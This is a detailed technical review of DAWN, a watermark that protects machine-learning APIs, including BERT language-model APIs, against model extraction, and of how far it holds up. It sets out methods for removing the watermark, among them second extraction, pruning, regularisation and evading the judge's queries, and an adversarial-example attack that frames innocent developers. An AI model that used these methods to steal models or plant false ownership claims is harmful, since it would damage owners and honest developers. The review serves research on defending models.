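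The cautious figure protects innocent developers when a client mainly sends inputs that the victim model handles badly, since the triggers are drawn from clients' queries. Suppose that all of a client's queries are of a new kind, which the victim model gets wrong 80% of the time and a newer rival gets right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two disagree on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of these inputs, so the rival repeats 77% of the reversed answers and passes the test at e = 0.3 without having copied anything. More triggers make this worse, because the binomial formula then gives even greater certainty. The matches also aren't independent of one another, since a rival that recognises one such input will recognise most of the others.

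### Registration and judgment

The formula applies only if the owner could not choose the triggers to suit the suspect model. A thief can also create a second "watermark" for the stolen model, so that both the thief and the owner hold one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes two ways to do this. In an ownership piracy attack, the thief retrains the stolen model on their own trigger set. In an ambiguity attack, the thief leaves the model unchanged and adjusts ordinary images until the model gives them the labels the thief wants.

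Szyller and colleagues use dates to settle competing claims to a model. The owner publishes a hash of the victim model, as a cryptographic commitment to it, on a timestamped public board such as a blockchain. The owner then publishes a commitment for each client's trigger set and false answers, linked to the model's hash, and may publish updated versions as the client sends more queries. The party whose model has the earlier entry wins.

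If the owner later suspects that a model is stolen, the judge receives that model's web address and, in confidence, the victim model and the trigger set of the client in question. The judge then makes five checks.

1. The judge hashes the trigger set and its false answers and finds the matching entry on the board.
2. The judge hashes the victim model and compares the result with the model hash in that entry.
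3. The judge confirms that the board recorded the victim model before it recorded the trigger set.
4. The judge queries the suspect model with the triggers and confirms that the share of misses is below e.
5. The judge runs the triggers through the victim model and confirms that its true prediction differs from the recorded answer every time.

The claim fails if any check fails. The judge also adjusts the probability of passing by chance to account for the number of watermarks the owner has registered for the model.

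The accused can contest the verdict only by showing that their model is older. They give the judge the original model, and the judge checks that it answers the triggers the same way as the public service. If the board holds a commitment to this model that predates the victim model's, the judge declares it original. Someone who built a model honestly but never registered it, or registered it after the owner registered theirs, cannot refute the claim. Liu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

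### When the thief uses several accounts

If a thief spreads the queries evenly over c accounts, each account's record contains only 1/c of the triggers. The owner must then multiply r_w by c so that each record contains enough triggers to prove ownership on its own.

Szyller and colleagues say they could protect their 256-class model against 35 colluding clients and lose less than 1% in utility, since 27 triggers per client comes to 945 in 100,000 queries. That is the most favourable row of their table. For the small digit classifier, protecting against 35 clients would raise the trigger rate from 0.43% to 14.9%. For a two-class model and 100,000 queries, protecting against ten clients would require a rate of 1.5% at e = 0.1 and 6.7% at e = 0.3.

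They expect a few tens of accomplices at most, and suggest that the provider require a verified phone number or credit card to make extra accounts hard to open. Providers can also look for accounts with similar queries or internet addresses. If an owner links the accounts in this way before registering the watermark, one joint record of normal size would be enough.

*BlackCATT* (2026) addresses collusion in federated learning, where several data owners train a model together. Each participant's copy gives its own labels to a shared trigger set, and a verifier who queries a leaked model updates a suspicion score for each participant after every answer. DAWN can't do this because it must give every client the same answer to the same input.

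That same rule weakens the evidence about who stole the model. Szyller and colleagues say that the judge can hold every client whose record passes responsible for the theft. But in their strongest attack, the thief queried the service with ImageNet photographs, which anybody can download. An honest client who submitted the same photographs would get the same false answers, so that client's record would pass too. The judge would still have proof that the model is a copy, but would accuse the honest client along with the thief.

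### Can an owner frame an innocent developer?

The protocol's dates mainly protect against thieves, and a dishonest owner can get around them in several ways. The easiest requires no special technique. Szyller and colleagues point out that anyone who can query two models can search for inputs on which they disagree and present the suspect model's answers as a watermark. Their registration rules are meant to prevent this, but they compare the dates of the two models and do not require the watermark to be older than the suspect model.

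An owner could therefore register a model, wait for a rival to launch one, query it, and register the inputs on which the two models disagree as some client's trigger set. Every recorded answer would differ from the owner's prediction and match the rival's, so all five checks would succeed. With two classes and a disagreement rate of 3.9%, about 3,900 ordinary inputs would supply 152 such triggers. If the judge also recomputed the keyed hash and accepted only inputs that DAWN would have selected at a rate of 0.5%, the owner would need around 775,000 inputs, which is expensive but possible. Requiring the watermark to predate the suspect's release would prevent this and burden honest owners little, since they can register a client's triggers while the client is still sending queries.

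Such a rule doesn't stop an owner who prepares the evidence before the rival exists. With two classes, the owner only has to collect inputs that the victim model gets wrong and record the opposite of its answers as their labels. Those labels are true, so any good rival will later agree with many of them. A model with a 2% error rate makes about 152 mistakes on 7,600 labelled inputs. The rival might still not match enough of the labels at a strict e, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. Liu and colleagues' version of the test blocks this trick by ignoring triggers whose recorded label is true, but the judge then has to know the true class of every trigger.

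Their own attack works with any number of classes and satisfies that condition. It uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer, with changes too small to matter to a person. These examples often fool other models trained on similar data. Against DAWN, the dishonest owner proceeds as follows.

1. The owner chooses a key and some inputs, and computes the false label that DAWN would assign to each.
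2. The owner alters each input slightly until the owner's model, and several others trained for the purpose, all give that false label.
3. The owner registers the altered inputs as queries from a client, and waits for a rival to appear.

DAWN's mapping function, which treats near-identical inputs the same way, helps the owner here. More than 88% of the altered images still produced the same hash as the originals, and the owner can throw away the rest.

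Liu and colleagues tried this with 100 triggers per claim. They had no access to the accused model, and their training data didn't overlap with that model's.

| Accused model | Matches, independent models without the attack (highest) | Matches, genuine copies (lowest) | Matches, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 1% | 76% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | 3% | 82% | 87.6% |
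| Amazon's Rekognition service, faces | 7% | 45% | 68.0% |

On ImageNet and on the faces, the innocent model matched more of the false answers than the weakest genuine copy did, so no threshold could accept all real copies and reject the false claim. According to the paper, the attack beats even the strictest threshold for DAWN and for all but one of the other schemes. The CIFAR-10 figures don't quite support this, since the innocent model matched 69.3% and the weakest copy matched 76%. At DAWN's setting of e = 0.5, though, all three false claims succeed. For the ten-class models, the binomial formula would put the chance of passing by luck at about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, even though the accusation is false.

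The strict tolerance that two classes require gives some protection against false accusations. An average of 68 matches in 100 is just below the 70 required at e = 0.3 and far below the 90 required at e = 0.1. But genuine copies of the face model matched as few as 45, so either tolerance would also clear some stolen models.

The attack takes little computation. For CIFAR-10 it took 14 minutes on one graphics processor, plus 18 minutes for each of ten helper models. The accuser's model can also be much less accurate than the accused model. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to meet the averaged threshold against one with 86.3%.

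The fifth check in DAWN's protocol stops the basic form of this attack, which is the one Liu and colleagues measured. Szyller and colleagues require the owner's model to give a label different from the false one, but the altered inputs make it give the false label. Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DAWN, leave this check out of their version of the protocol and discuss it as a possible addition. They say the owner could get past it by retraining the model, before registering anything, to classify the altered inputs correctly, while rivals without this training would remain vulnerable. This would probably work, because it resembles a standard method for hardening a model, but they report no separate results for it.

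Later work has mostly confirmed that dates alone are insufficient. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrated false claims against three fingerprinting methods, which recognise a model by its natural behaviour rather than a planted mark, and *SWAP* (2025) defines the same attack for the learned prompts that adapt image-and-text models. *MeMark* (2026), which hides its mark in a network's internal states, found that a claimant could get a valid response from a model in which they had embedded nothing. It therefore has the owner publish a timestamped commitment that ties the secret key to an exact version of the model. This helps against false claims on models that already exist, but it doesn't protect a developer whose model comes later, which is the case that Liu and colleagues exploit.

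In other proposals, the accuser doesn't choose the evidence. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024) derives the verification signals from a secret key, so that a claimant can't fit them to a particular suspect. In *iSeal* (2025), only the judge holds and sends the test prompts. DAWN can't easily adopt iSeal's method, because its triggers have to come from clients' queries. A judge who invented them would be testing for answers that the thief never received.

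The judge could instead train a few independent models and reject any watermark that they also appear to carry. This would catch most transferable examples if the judge limits how often an accuser may file claims, since the accuser can learn something about the judge's models from each one. Developers can also make their own models more resistant to false claims. In one CIFAR-10 test by Liu and colleagues, this cut the matches from 94.3% to 32.5% for a type of false claim used against other schemes. However, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and they put the training time at 3 to 30 times the usual.

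For DAWN, Liu and colleagues propose that clients sign their queries, perhaps in periodic batches to save effort, so that the owner can't alter an input afterwards. The owner could still persuade a client to sign altered inputs, or open an account under another name and sign them. The researchers suggest punishing the client who signed, but concede that this may not always be realistic.

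## Does the watermark take hold in the stolen model, and can the thief remove it?

A proof of ownership depends on the surrogate learning the false answers and still giving them when the judge queries it. Szyller and colleagues tested this on the six image classifiers for which they had calculated watermarking rates. They kept the tolerated error rate at e = 0.5, so a surrogate had to repeat more than half of the false answers to count as a copy.

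### Two attacks on six classifiers

In the PRADA attack on the three small networks, the thief starts with ten natural images per class for digits and traffic signs and 1,000 per class for CIFAR-10. The thief trains a surrogate on the model's answers to these images, uses it to craft synthetic images for another round of queries, and repeats this four to eight times. The thief sees only the winning class and trains the surrogate from scratch.

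The three large networks were tested against the KnockOff attack. The thief starts with ResNet34, a standard image network with about 21 million parameters, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The thief sends 100,000 of those photographs to the victim model, receives the full list of probabilities for each, and fine-tunes ResNet34 (continues its training) on the photographs and probabilities.

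| Victim model | Attack | Watermark accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | PRADA | 100.00% |
| Traffic signs, small network | PRADA | 98.23% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | PRADA | 71.17% |
| Traffic signs, large network | KnockOff | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | KnockOff | 100.00% |
| Everyday objects, large network | KnockOff | 93.54% |

All six surrogates pass the test. The thief in these experiments did nothing to resist the watermark, so the results show only that surrogates learn the false answers through ordinary training.

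The watermark accuracy of the large traffic-sign surrogate is doubtful. The paper first reports it as 100%, but two later tables give 72.54% as the starting value before any pruning or noise. The test accuracy is 97.72% in all the tables that report it, so they probably describe the same model. With 43 classes, either figure would prove the theft, but the lower one leaves the thief much less of the watermark to remove.

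The digit result also rests on very few triggers. Later tests of that surrogate give watermark accuracies such as 92.30%, 53.84% and 7.69%, which are 12/13, 7/13 and 1/13. The trigger set therefore seems to have held 13 inputs, far fewer than the 109 required by the paper's calculation. A model guessing among ten classes would match all 13 about once in 10¹³ attempts, so a full match is strong evidence, but it falls far short of the paper's target confidence.

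### Can the thief train the false answers out?

The thief controls the training and can try to keep the surrogate from memorising exceptions. Szyller and colleagues tested whether this works, using a thief better equipped than any real one. Their thief has the entire public training set for each task, with correct labels on everything except 250 randomly chosen triggers. They regard 250 as the worst case for the owner, because the network has to learn that many isolated errors.

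They tried two kinds of regularisation. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that no single unit can carry a memorised example. Weight decay penalises large parameter values. ResNet34 has no dropout layers, so for dropout in large models they used DenseNet121 instead. The table gives values from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the best test accuracy, which is when a thief would want to stop training.

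| Surrogate | Training | Watermark accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | Plain | 92% | 79% |
| | Dropout 0.3 | 35% | 75% |
| | Dropout 0.5 | 25% | 77% |
| | Weight decay | 32% | 72% |
| Traffic signs, small | Plain | 95% | 89% |
| | Dropout 0.5 | 98% | 90% |
| | Weight decay | 17% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, large | Plain | 99% | 90% |
| | Dropout 0.5 | 97% | 88% |
| | Weight decay | 100% | 89% |
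| Everyday objects, large | Plain | 93% | 73% |
| | Dropout 0.5 | 22% | 49% |
| | Weight decay | 69% | 68% |

Regularisation did not help the thief remove the watermark from the large CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models. Szyller and colleagues had expected this because these networks have so much spare capacity. On everyday objects, dropout removed most of the watermark but also a third of the model's accuracy. The thief clearly benefited only with the small CIFAR-10 network, where dropout at 0.5 cut watermark accuracy from 92% to 25% and lowered test accuracy by two points.

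Szyller and colleagues reply that the judge could raise e to 0.8 and still reliably identify such a surrogate as stolen, because 250 triggers are enough. With ten classes, this does not meet their own standard. A model that guesses at random would match at least 50 of 250 triggers about 1.7 times in a million, so a search through a million clients' watermarks would turn up one or two chance matches on average. The remedy doesn't work for a two-class model, because e has to stay below 0.5.

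Their other reply is better. They chose the strength of the weight decay to make the gap between test and watermark accuracy as wide as possible, which requires knowing the triggers. A thief doesn't know them, so can't measure watermark accuracy or tell whether a setting has worked. They add that the thief lacks labelled test data for choosing when to stop, and that test accuracy fluctuates widely under regularisation. With dropout at 0.3, a digit network's test accuracy moved between 10% and 50% while its training loss stayed low. But a thief can set aside some of the API's own answers as a test set. At a watermarking rate below 0.5%, the few false answers would barely affect the measurement, at least when the thief's queries resemble the real task.

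The thief could also choose a network too small to learn the watermark. With slight weight decay, the smallest digit network, with 62,346 parameters, reached 96% test accuracy and 98% watermark accuracy, so it could learn both the task and the watermark. With plain training, it ended at 11% test accuracy and 14% watermark accuracy, close to guessing. Szyller and colleagues take the plain result as evidence that a network too small for the watermark is also too small for the task, but the weight decay result in their own table suggests that the plain run failed to train.

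### Language models and short training

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* tested the idea independently on text. Both the victim and the thief started from BERT, a public language model that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. The thief built 392,702 queries from Wikipedia text for MNLI, which sorts pairs of sentences into three classes, and 87,599 for SQuAD, which asks for the passage of a text that answers a question. At a watermarking rate of 0.1%, about 393 of the MNLI queries and 88 of the SQuAD queries were triggers. Test performance on SQuAD is an F1 score, which measures how much the words of two answers overlap.

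| Task | Training | Test performance | False answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, probabilities returned | No watermark, 3 epochs | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| | Watermark, 3 epochs | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| | Watermark, 10 epochs | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| MNLI, class only | No watermark, 3 epochs | 77.1% | 1.0% |
| | Watermark, 3 epochs | 76.3% | 55.1% |
| | Watermark, 10 epochs | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| SQuAD | No watermark, 3 epochs | F1 of 86.2 | 0.0% |
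| | Watermark, 3 epochs | F1 of 86.3 | 5.7% |
| | Watermark, 10 epochs | F1 of 84.8 | 74.7% |

The mark clearly comes from the false answers, since unmarked copies hardly ever give them. But its strength depends on how long the thief trains. Ten epochs embedded the mark firmly but made every surrogate slightly worse, so the thief has a reason to train for less time. After three epochs, the SQuAD surrogate repeated only about one in twenty false answers word for word, and the test with e = 0.5 would not have flagged it. The MNLI surrogate at three epochs repeated about 207 of its 393 false answers, about ten more than the test requires.

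A thief who stops training early because the model performs best at that point can end up with a weak watermark without knowing there was one. The digit networks of Szyller and colleagues also show that the watermark depends on training length. The larger network needed 100 epochs to learn both the task and the triggers, but ten to learn the task alone. They argue that a thief has no baseline to compare against and so won't notice the difference. That is true, but a thief who trains for a small, fixed number of epochs doesn't need to notice it to avoid learning the triggers.

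The BERT paper also extracted models for two yes-or-no tasks, sentiment and true-or-false questions, but did not test the watermark on either. It lists three ways to get around the watermark but does not test them. The thief could train with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the model. The thief could also extract a second model from the surrogate, or give random answers whenever a query exactly matches a training input.

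### Finding the false answers before training

DAWN's mapping function is meant to stop a thief who compares the model's answers on slightly altered copies of an input. To test it, Szyller and colleagues took 10,000 images of handwritten digits, 121 of them triggers, and sent ten altered copies of each at five sizes of alteration.

The paper reports that the mapping held in more than 85% of cases for small alterations, and concludes that 85% of the trigger set stays in the thief's data. But the percentages are shares of the 1,210 altered queries, not of the 121 triggers, and the thief discards an input if any one of its ten copies gives a different answer. If the failures were spread independently over the copies, a trigger would survive all ten only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). If they were concentrated in a few unstable triggers, nearly 85% of triggers would survive. The paper doesn't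 report which is the case, and the surrogate would be above the judge's threshold at one end of that range and below it at the other.

The check has little downside for the thief. The victim model's own prediction changed in only 0.07% to 0.26% of the altered queries for ordinary inputs, compared with 3% to 13% for triggers. A keyed hash should select triggers regardless of how stable their predictions are, and Szyller and colleagues do not explain the gap.

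Larger alterations to the images are harder to resist. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes, including DAWN, against a wide range of removal attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They designed one attack, smooth retraining, specifically for DAWN. As in the smoothing attack of Xu and colleagues, the thief trains on answers averaged over several altered copies of each image, such as cropped or flipped ones. On CIFAR-10 it was the only attack that removed DAWN's mark, and the surrogate lost less than one point of test accuracy. Their description of DAWN includes the check for similar inputs, so the altered copies presumably got past it.

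The phrase "the only attack" makes DAWN sound more robust than it is. Lukas and colleagues counted a mark as removed only if the watermark accuracy fell below a level derived from 30 unmarked models, which for DAWN on CIFAR-10 was 16.41%. A surrogate that repeated 40% of DAWN's false answers would therefore count as marked in their study, but DAWN's own test, with e = 0.5, would not identify it as stolen. They also did not try pruning or fine-tuning on a surrogate obtained by ordinary extraction. Those attacks require the surrogate's parameters, so they first obtained a surrogate by smooth retraining, which had already removed the mark. On ImageNet, too, they found no scheme that withstood every attack.

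The thief can also try to find the false answers by looking inside a trained surrogate. Tools such as Neural Cleanse search for a fixed pattern that triggers a backdoor, such as a yellow square added to images. DAWN's triggers are ordinary images with wrong labels, so there is no pattern to find. Szyller and colleagues therefore tried a more general method with three steps.

1. The thief trains a network on all the data, including the false answers.
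2. For each training input, the thief records the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to three numbers, and sorts the inputs into two clusters.
3. The thief discards the smaller cluster, which should contain the mislabelled inputs.

On average over six models, the smaller activation cluster held 26.4% of all the data and 67 of the 250 triggers, or 26.8%, so discarding it would have removed about as many triggers as discarding a random quarter of the data. The method also flagged networks that had no watermark. It came closest to working on the small traffic-sign network, where discarding 5.9% of the data would have removed 59 triggers. On the small CIFAR-10 network it found only three. The surrogate learns each false answer as a separate exception, and the activations for these exceptions are scattered among the normal ones.

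Neither Szyller and colleagues nor the BERT paper tried a simpler check, in which the thief trains one model on half of the answers and uses it to screen the other half. A model that has never seen a false answer is unlikely to reproduce it. On MNLI, the extracted model matched the victim model on 82.2% of fresh test inputs. Screening would therefore discard at least 18% of the truthful answers, mostly the difficult ones, and leave roughly a tenth of the false ones. The loss in accuracy would depend on how much those difficult examples matter, but the mark would almost certainly fail at e = 0.5.

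### Throwing away half of the answers

A thief who can't find the false answers can discard answers at random. If the thief keeps slightly less than half of the data, the surrogate is trained on fewer than half of its triggers, so it repeats fewer than 50% of them even if it memorizes its training data perfectly. Szyller and colleagues accept that this works but consider it unrealistic, because the thief either ends up with a worse model or has to collect and pay for twice as many queries.

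They report no experiment on this, but other measurements suggest that the loss of accuracy is modest. The BERT paper reports results for unmarked models extracted with different numbers of queries. Halving the number lowered accuracy on MNLI from 77.8% to 75.9% and the F1 score on SQuAD from 86.1 to 83.8. Accuracy on sentiment classification barely changed (91.4% with all the queries, 91.7% with half). In Szyller and colleagues' own repeated extractions, test accuracy leveled off before the attacks had used up their queries.

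The owner can respond by tolerating more errors. With ten classes, setting e = 0.6 meets the paper's target with about 180 triggers instead of 109, and would catch a thief who discards half. The thief can then discard two thirds, and the owner can raise the tolerance again. At each step, the thief needs more queries and every honest client receives more false answers. The owner can't respond this way when there are only two classes.

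### Extracting the surrogate a second time

The most effective removal method uses the same weakness that defeats ordinary watermarks. The thief extracts a surrogate from the protected API, sends the surrogate fresh inputs that do not include the memorised triggers, and trains a final copy on its answers. The second extraction sends nothing to the owner's API. *SEW* (2026), a paper on strengthening watermarks, still lists retraining on a marked model's answers as a standard removal attack.

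Szyller and colleagues tried two versions, one in which the thief trains the final copy from scratch and one in which the thief fine-tunes the surrogate on the new answers.

| Victim model and attack | Test accuracy of the surrogate | Second extraction: test accuracy | Second extraction: watermark accuracy | Fine-tuning: test accuracy | Fine-tuning: watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small, PRADA | 71.10% | 49.06% | 11.11% | 63.67% | 22.22% |
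| Traffic signs, small, PRADA | 50.66% | 29.51% | 3.36% | 42.09% | 9.24% |
| CIFAR-10, small, PRADA | 45.7% | 37.80% | 3.04% | 38.41% | 4.06% |
| Traffic signs, large, KnockOff | 97.72% | 97.30% | 17.64% | 97.22% | 7.81% |
| CIFAR-10, large, KnockOff | 88.41% | 84.85% | 11.88% | 84.93% | 16.83% |
| Everyday objects, large, KnockOff | 71.98% | 70.95% | 9.67% | 70.81% | 22.58% |

Both versions removed the mark in every case, since no final copy repeated more than 23% of the false answers. The loss of accuracy depended on the thief's data. The KnockOff thief used another 100,000 ImageNet photographs and lost between 0.4 and 3.6 points of test accuracy. The PRADA thief had to divide a small stock of natural images between the two extractions, and most of the final copies were less than half as accurate as the victim model.

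Szyller and colleagues concede in an appendix that DAWN cannot protect against extraction by a thief with unlimited access to natural data. In their closing checklist, they still count the watermark as unremovable, arguing that a second extraction makes the surrogate unusable. That is true only of the three PRADA rows. The thief also doesn't need unlimited data, since 200,000 photographs from a public collection were enough in these experiments.

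The defence therefore depends on the thief having little data, as with medical images that privacy rules keep from being shared. It has three weaknesses.

The PRADA thief may have lost more accuracy than necessary. At the paper's recommended rates, the natural images that start an attack on the digit or traffic-sign network would contain less than one trigger on average, so the thief could probably use all these images in both extractions and generate new synthetic images for the second. Szyller and colleagues did not test this variant.

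A thief may also need much less data than assumed. Lukas and colleagues found that a thief who starts from a network already trained on other images needs only about 5,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to come within five points of the victim model's accuracy. Training from scratch took about 20,000. DAWN would use a trigger rate of 0.109% for the large CIFAR-10 model, so 5,000 queries would contain about five triggers, which is too few for a proof even if the thief doesn't try to remove the watermark.

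Newer removal methods also need little data. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested an attack by a thief who has the surrogate's parameters and 5% of the CIFAR-10 data. The thief adds strong adversarial noise to some of the images and labels them at random, then resets the network's last layer and fine-tunes on the noisy and clean images together. The random labels break up the regions of input space where watermarks are likely to be. The attack cut the success rate of Jia and colleagues' entangled watermark by 91.25% and reduced the model's accuracy by 0.54%. Eight earlier removal methods had each failed to remove all the watermarks in the test.

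Xiao and colleagues did not test their removal attack on DAWN. The attack targets watermarks that add a pattern to an image and relabel it, and DAWN adds no pattern. Part of the attack should still work, because fine-tuning alone removed DAWN's watermark in the experiments above, but how well it would work with so little data is unknown. Xiao and colleagues also propose their own watermark, which the owner trains into the victim model as an additional class of unrelated inputs. Its success rate was still at least 70.15% after both extraction and their removal attack.

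### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Developers use it to shrink models, and a thief might hope that it erases the memorised false predictions before it does much harm to the rest of the model. Szyller and colleagues zeroed randomly chosen weights in all six surrogates and concluded that pruning cannot remove the watermark without ruining the model.

Five of the six support this. With half the weights removed, the large CIFAR-10 surrogate still repeated 81.18% of the false answers. The everyday-objects surrogate still repeated 61.29% and lost eight points of accuracy. The small CIFAR-10 surrogate dropped to 16.58%, but its test accuracy fell from 60.95% to 44.96%.

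The large traffic-sign surrogate is the exception. With half its weights set to zero, it kept a test accuracy of 97.41%, down from 97.72%, but its watermark accuracy fell to 33.34%, well under the threshold. At 40% pruning, its watermark accuracy was 50.98%, or 26 of 51 triggers, just enough to judge the model stolen. These results come from the tables that put this surrogate's watermark accuracy at 72.54% before pruning. If the 100% figure is correct instead, the watermark might have survived.

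Szyller and colleagues also argue that a thief who doesn't know the triggers can't tell how much to prune, since the right amount differs from model to model. But a thief can measure test accuracy and prune until it starts to fall. This would have removed the watermark from the traffic-sign model but not from the large CIFAR-10 model. Pruning therefore doesn't always work, but the thief loses almost nothing by trying it.

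### Recognising the judge's queries

A thief who has failed to remove the watermark can still try to hide it. Every trigger the judge sends is an input the thief once sent to the owner, so the thief can store hashes of all those inputs, check each incoming query against them, and give a different answer when one matches. Szyller and colleagues found that such a lookup takes 28 to 44 milliseconds.

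The judge can defeat it by adding a little noise to each trigger, which changes the hash. The surrogates still gave the false answers to slightly noisy triggers. At a noise level of 0.25, all six stayed above the 50% threshold, though two only just (51.36% and 51.61%). At 0.4, three fell below it.

To recognise noisy triggers, the thief must search all the stored inputs for a near match to each query. With 100,000 ImageNet photographs, this took between 1.4 and 7.4 seconds per query, depending on the measure of distance, which Szyller and colleagues consider too slow for a commercial service. With small digit images it took less than a second. Their search compares images pixel by pixel, but a thief could instead compare the 512 numbers that ResNet34 computes for each image in its last hidden layer. For 100,000 stored images, this takes about 51 million multiplications, which a graphics processor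 should finish in milliseconds. The thief would also have to choose how close a match must be before the service changes its answer. If the limit is too loose, the service will give wrong answers to some of the thief's own customers.

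## Why does the watermark not stop the extraction?

DAWN is not designed to stop extraction. Szyller and colleagues doubt that any general defence could prevent it. They assume that the thief will succeed, so they care whether the surrogate repeats the false answers, regardless of its accuracy on the ordinary task.

### How good the stolen copy is

Szyller and colleagues ran each attack against the unprotected victim model and again with DAWN in place.

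| Victim model | Attack | Test accuracy of the victim | Surrogate without DAWN | Surrogate with DAWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | PRADA | 98.71% | 95% | 78.93% |
| Traffic signs, small | PRADA | 91.50% | 61.00% | 61.43% |
| CIFAR-10, small | PRADA | 84.53% | 60.03% | 60.95% |
| Traffic signs, large | KnockOff | 98.42% | 97.43% | 97.72% |
| CIFAR-10, large | KnockOff | 94.66% | 88.27% | 88.41% |
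| Everyday objects, large | KnockOff | 74.62% | 72.74% | 71.98% |

In five of the six cases the surrogate's accuracy changed by less than one point, and in four of those it rose. False labels don't normally improve a model, so these differences are probably ordinary variation between training runs. The thief who copied the protected traffic-sign model still got a classifier with 97.72% test accuracy.

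The small digit classifier is the exception, but the false answers alone can hardly explain its drop in accuracy from 95% to 78.93%. In their regularisation experiments, Szyller and colleagues trained the same network on 60,000 digits, 250 of them (0.42%) with false labels. That is almost exactly the rate they recommend for protecting this model, and the network still reached 97%.

The PRADA thief started with only a hundred natural digits, and false answers may do more damage when data are that scarce. The thief may also have sent fewer queries in this run, since its apparent 13 triggers, at a rate of 0.426%, correspond to about 3,000 queries instead of 25,600. A copy trained on an eighth of the data would probably be worse even if every answer were true. A later table in the paper lists this surrogate's accuracy as 71.10%, so the figure isn't stable, and an owner could not count on a loss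 like this.

### Why the false answers do so little damage

At the recommended rate, 109 of every 100,000 answers from the large CIFAR-10 model are deliberately false. The model also misclassifies 5.34% of its ordinary test images, so its unintended mistakes outnumber the deliberate ones by about 49 to one.

Training also averages over examples. Suppose a thief sends many photographs of coats and the owner falsifies a share r of the answers, spread evenly over the other m − 1 classes. In the thief's data, a share 1 − r of the photographs then have the label "coat", and a share r/(m − 1) have each wrong label. "Coat" remains the most common label as long as 1 − r > r/(m − 1), or r < (m − 1)/m. That limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. Even if the owner falsified a fifth of all answers from a ten-class model, "coat" would outnumber each wrong label by 36 to one.

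This reasoning assumes that there are many similar examples. It also assumes that false labels fall on them regardless of their content, which the keyed hash ensures. With limited data, a large network memorises the false labels as well as learning the general rule, and a high rate of false labels would interfere with that rule. At 0.1%, they remain isolated exceptions. The surrogate mislabels a particular photograph and perhaps near copies of it, which its users will hardly ever submit.

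Honest clients don't benefit from the averaging that happens in training, because each of them acts on single answers. If the owner raised the rate of false answers until the copy became useless, the service would become useless first. To hurt the thief more than the clients, the owner would have to select the false answers deliberately, but DAWN picks them at random.

A thief can avoid the watermark by solving for the model's parameters instead of training on its answers. Oliynyk and colleagues describe equation-solving attacks, which recover a simple model's parameters exactly when the thief knows its type. Take a logistic regression, a standard two-class model, with 100 input features. The logarithm of its predicted odds is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so each answer gives one linear equation, and 101 answers are enough to find the 100 weights and the constant. At a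 watermarking rate of 0.5%, all 101 answers are true about 60% of the time. If one is false, the solution fails to predict further answers, and the thief can try again with other queries. The resulting copy has the original's weights and doesn't reproduce the false answers.

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer neural networks directly from very precise outputs. They also proved that some networks require an impractical number of queries, so direct recovery is not a general threat to large models. Szyller and colleagues limit their claims to surrogate neural networks trained on the original model's answers.

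### What has to happen before the proof counts

In *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, Boenisch (2020) calls watermarking a passive defence because it can detect a theft but not prevent it, and regards this as its largest limitation. Several things must happen before the thief suffers any consequence.

1. **The owner has to find the copy.** Nothing alerts the owner when someone puts a surrogate on the market. The owner has to notice a suspicious rival or test services speculatively.
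2. **The copy has to accept the judge's inputs.** DAWN needs only an interface, but it must let the judge submit the triggers. If the thief builds a stolen image classifier into a camera that analyses only its own pictures, the judge has no easy way to send it a file.
3. **The test has to succeed.** The thief must not have removed the watermark, and the judge can't repeat the test indefinitely. Boenisch reports the objection that a public verification hands the trigger set to the thief. The remedy is to split the triggers and use only some of them each time. With 54 of DAWN's 109 triggers and ten classes, the chance that a guessing model passes rises from below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶ to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ per test.
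4. **Someone with authority has to act.** DAWN's judge delivers a verdict and has no power to shut down a service or award damages. Boenisch writes that legal and organisational procedures will have to change before owners can assert claims based on watermarks.

### The thief who keeps the copy private

Szyller and colleagues leave out the thief who keeps the surrogate private. They justify this by comparing their watermark to those in images and music, which are also useless as proof until someone has access to the suspected copy. They focus on thieves who open a competing service because these do the most damage to the owner's business.

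Other attackers copy a model to prepare a further attack on it. Jagielski and colleagues call this reconnaissance and distinguish it from theft, where the motive is economic. A thief who wants a product cares about accuracy, meaning correct answers, while an attacker on reconnaissance cares about fidelity, meaning the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. If a traffic-sign classifier misreads a certain faded stop sign, a competitor would prefer a copy that reads it correctly, but the attacker wants one that misreads it too.

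The private copy lets the attacker develop misleading inputs without the owner seeing the attempts. Someone who can only query the API has to find such inputs by trial and error, and the owner can log every query. With the copy's weights, the attacker can calculate which small change to an input would alter the answer, test thousands of versions privately, and send only the finished input to the original. Oliynyk and colleagues call the share of such inputs that also fool the original "transferability". Jagielski and colleagues add that a faithful copy helps an attacker determine whether a particular record was in the victim's training data. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, likewise treat extraction as a step towards recovering training data and creating adversarial inputs.

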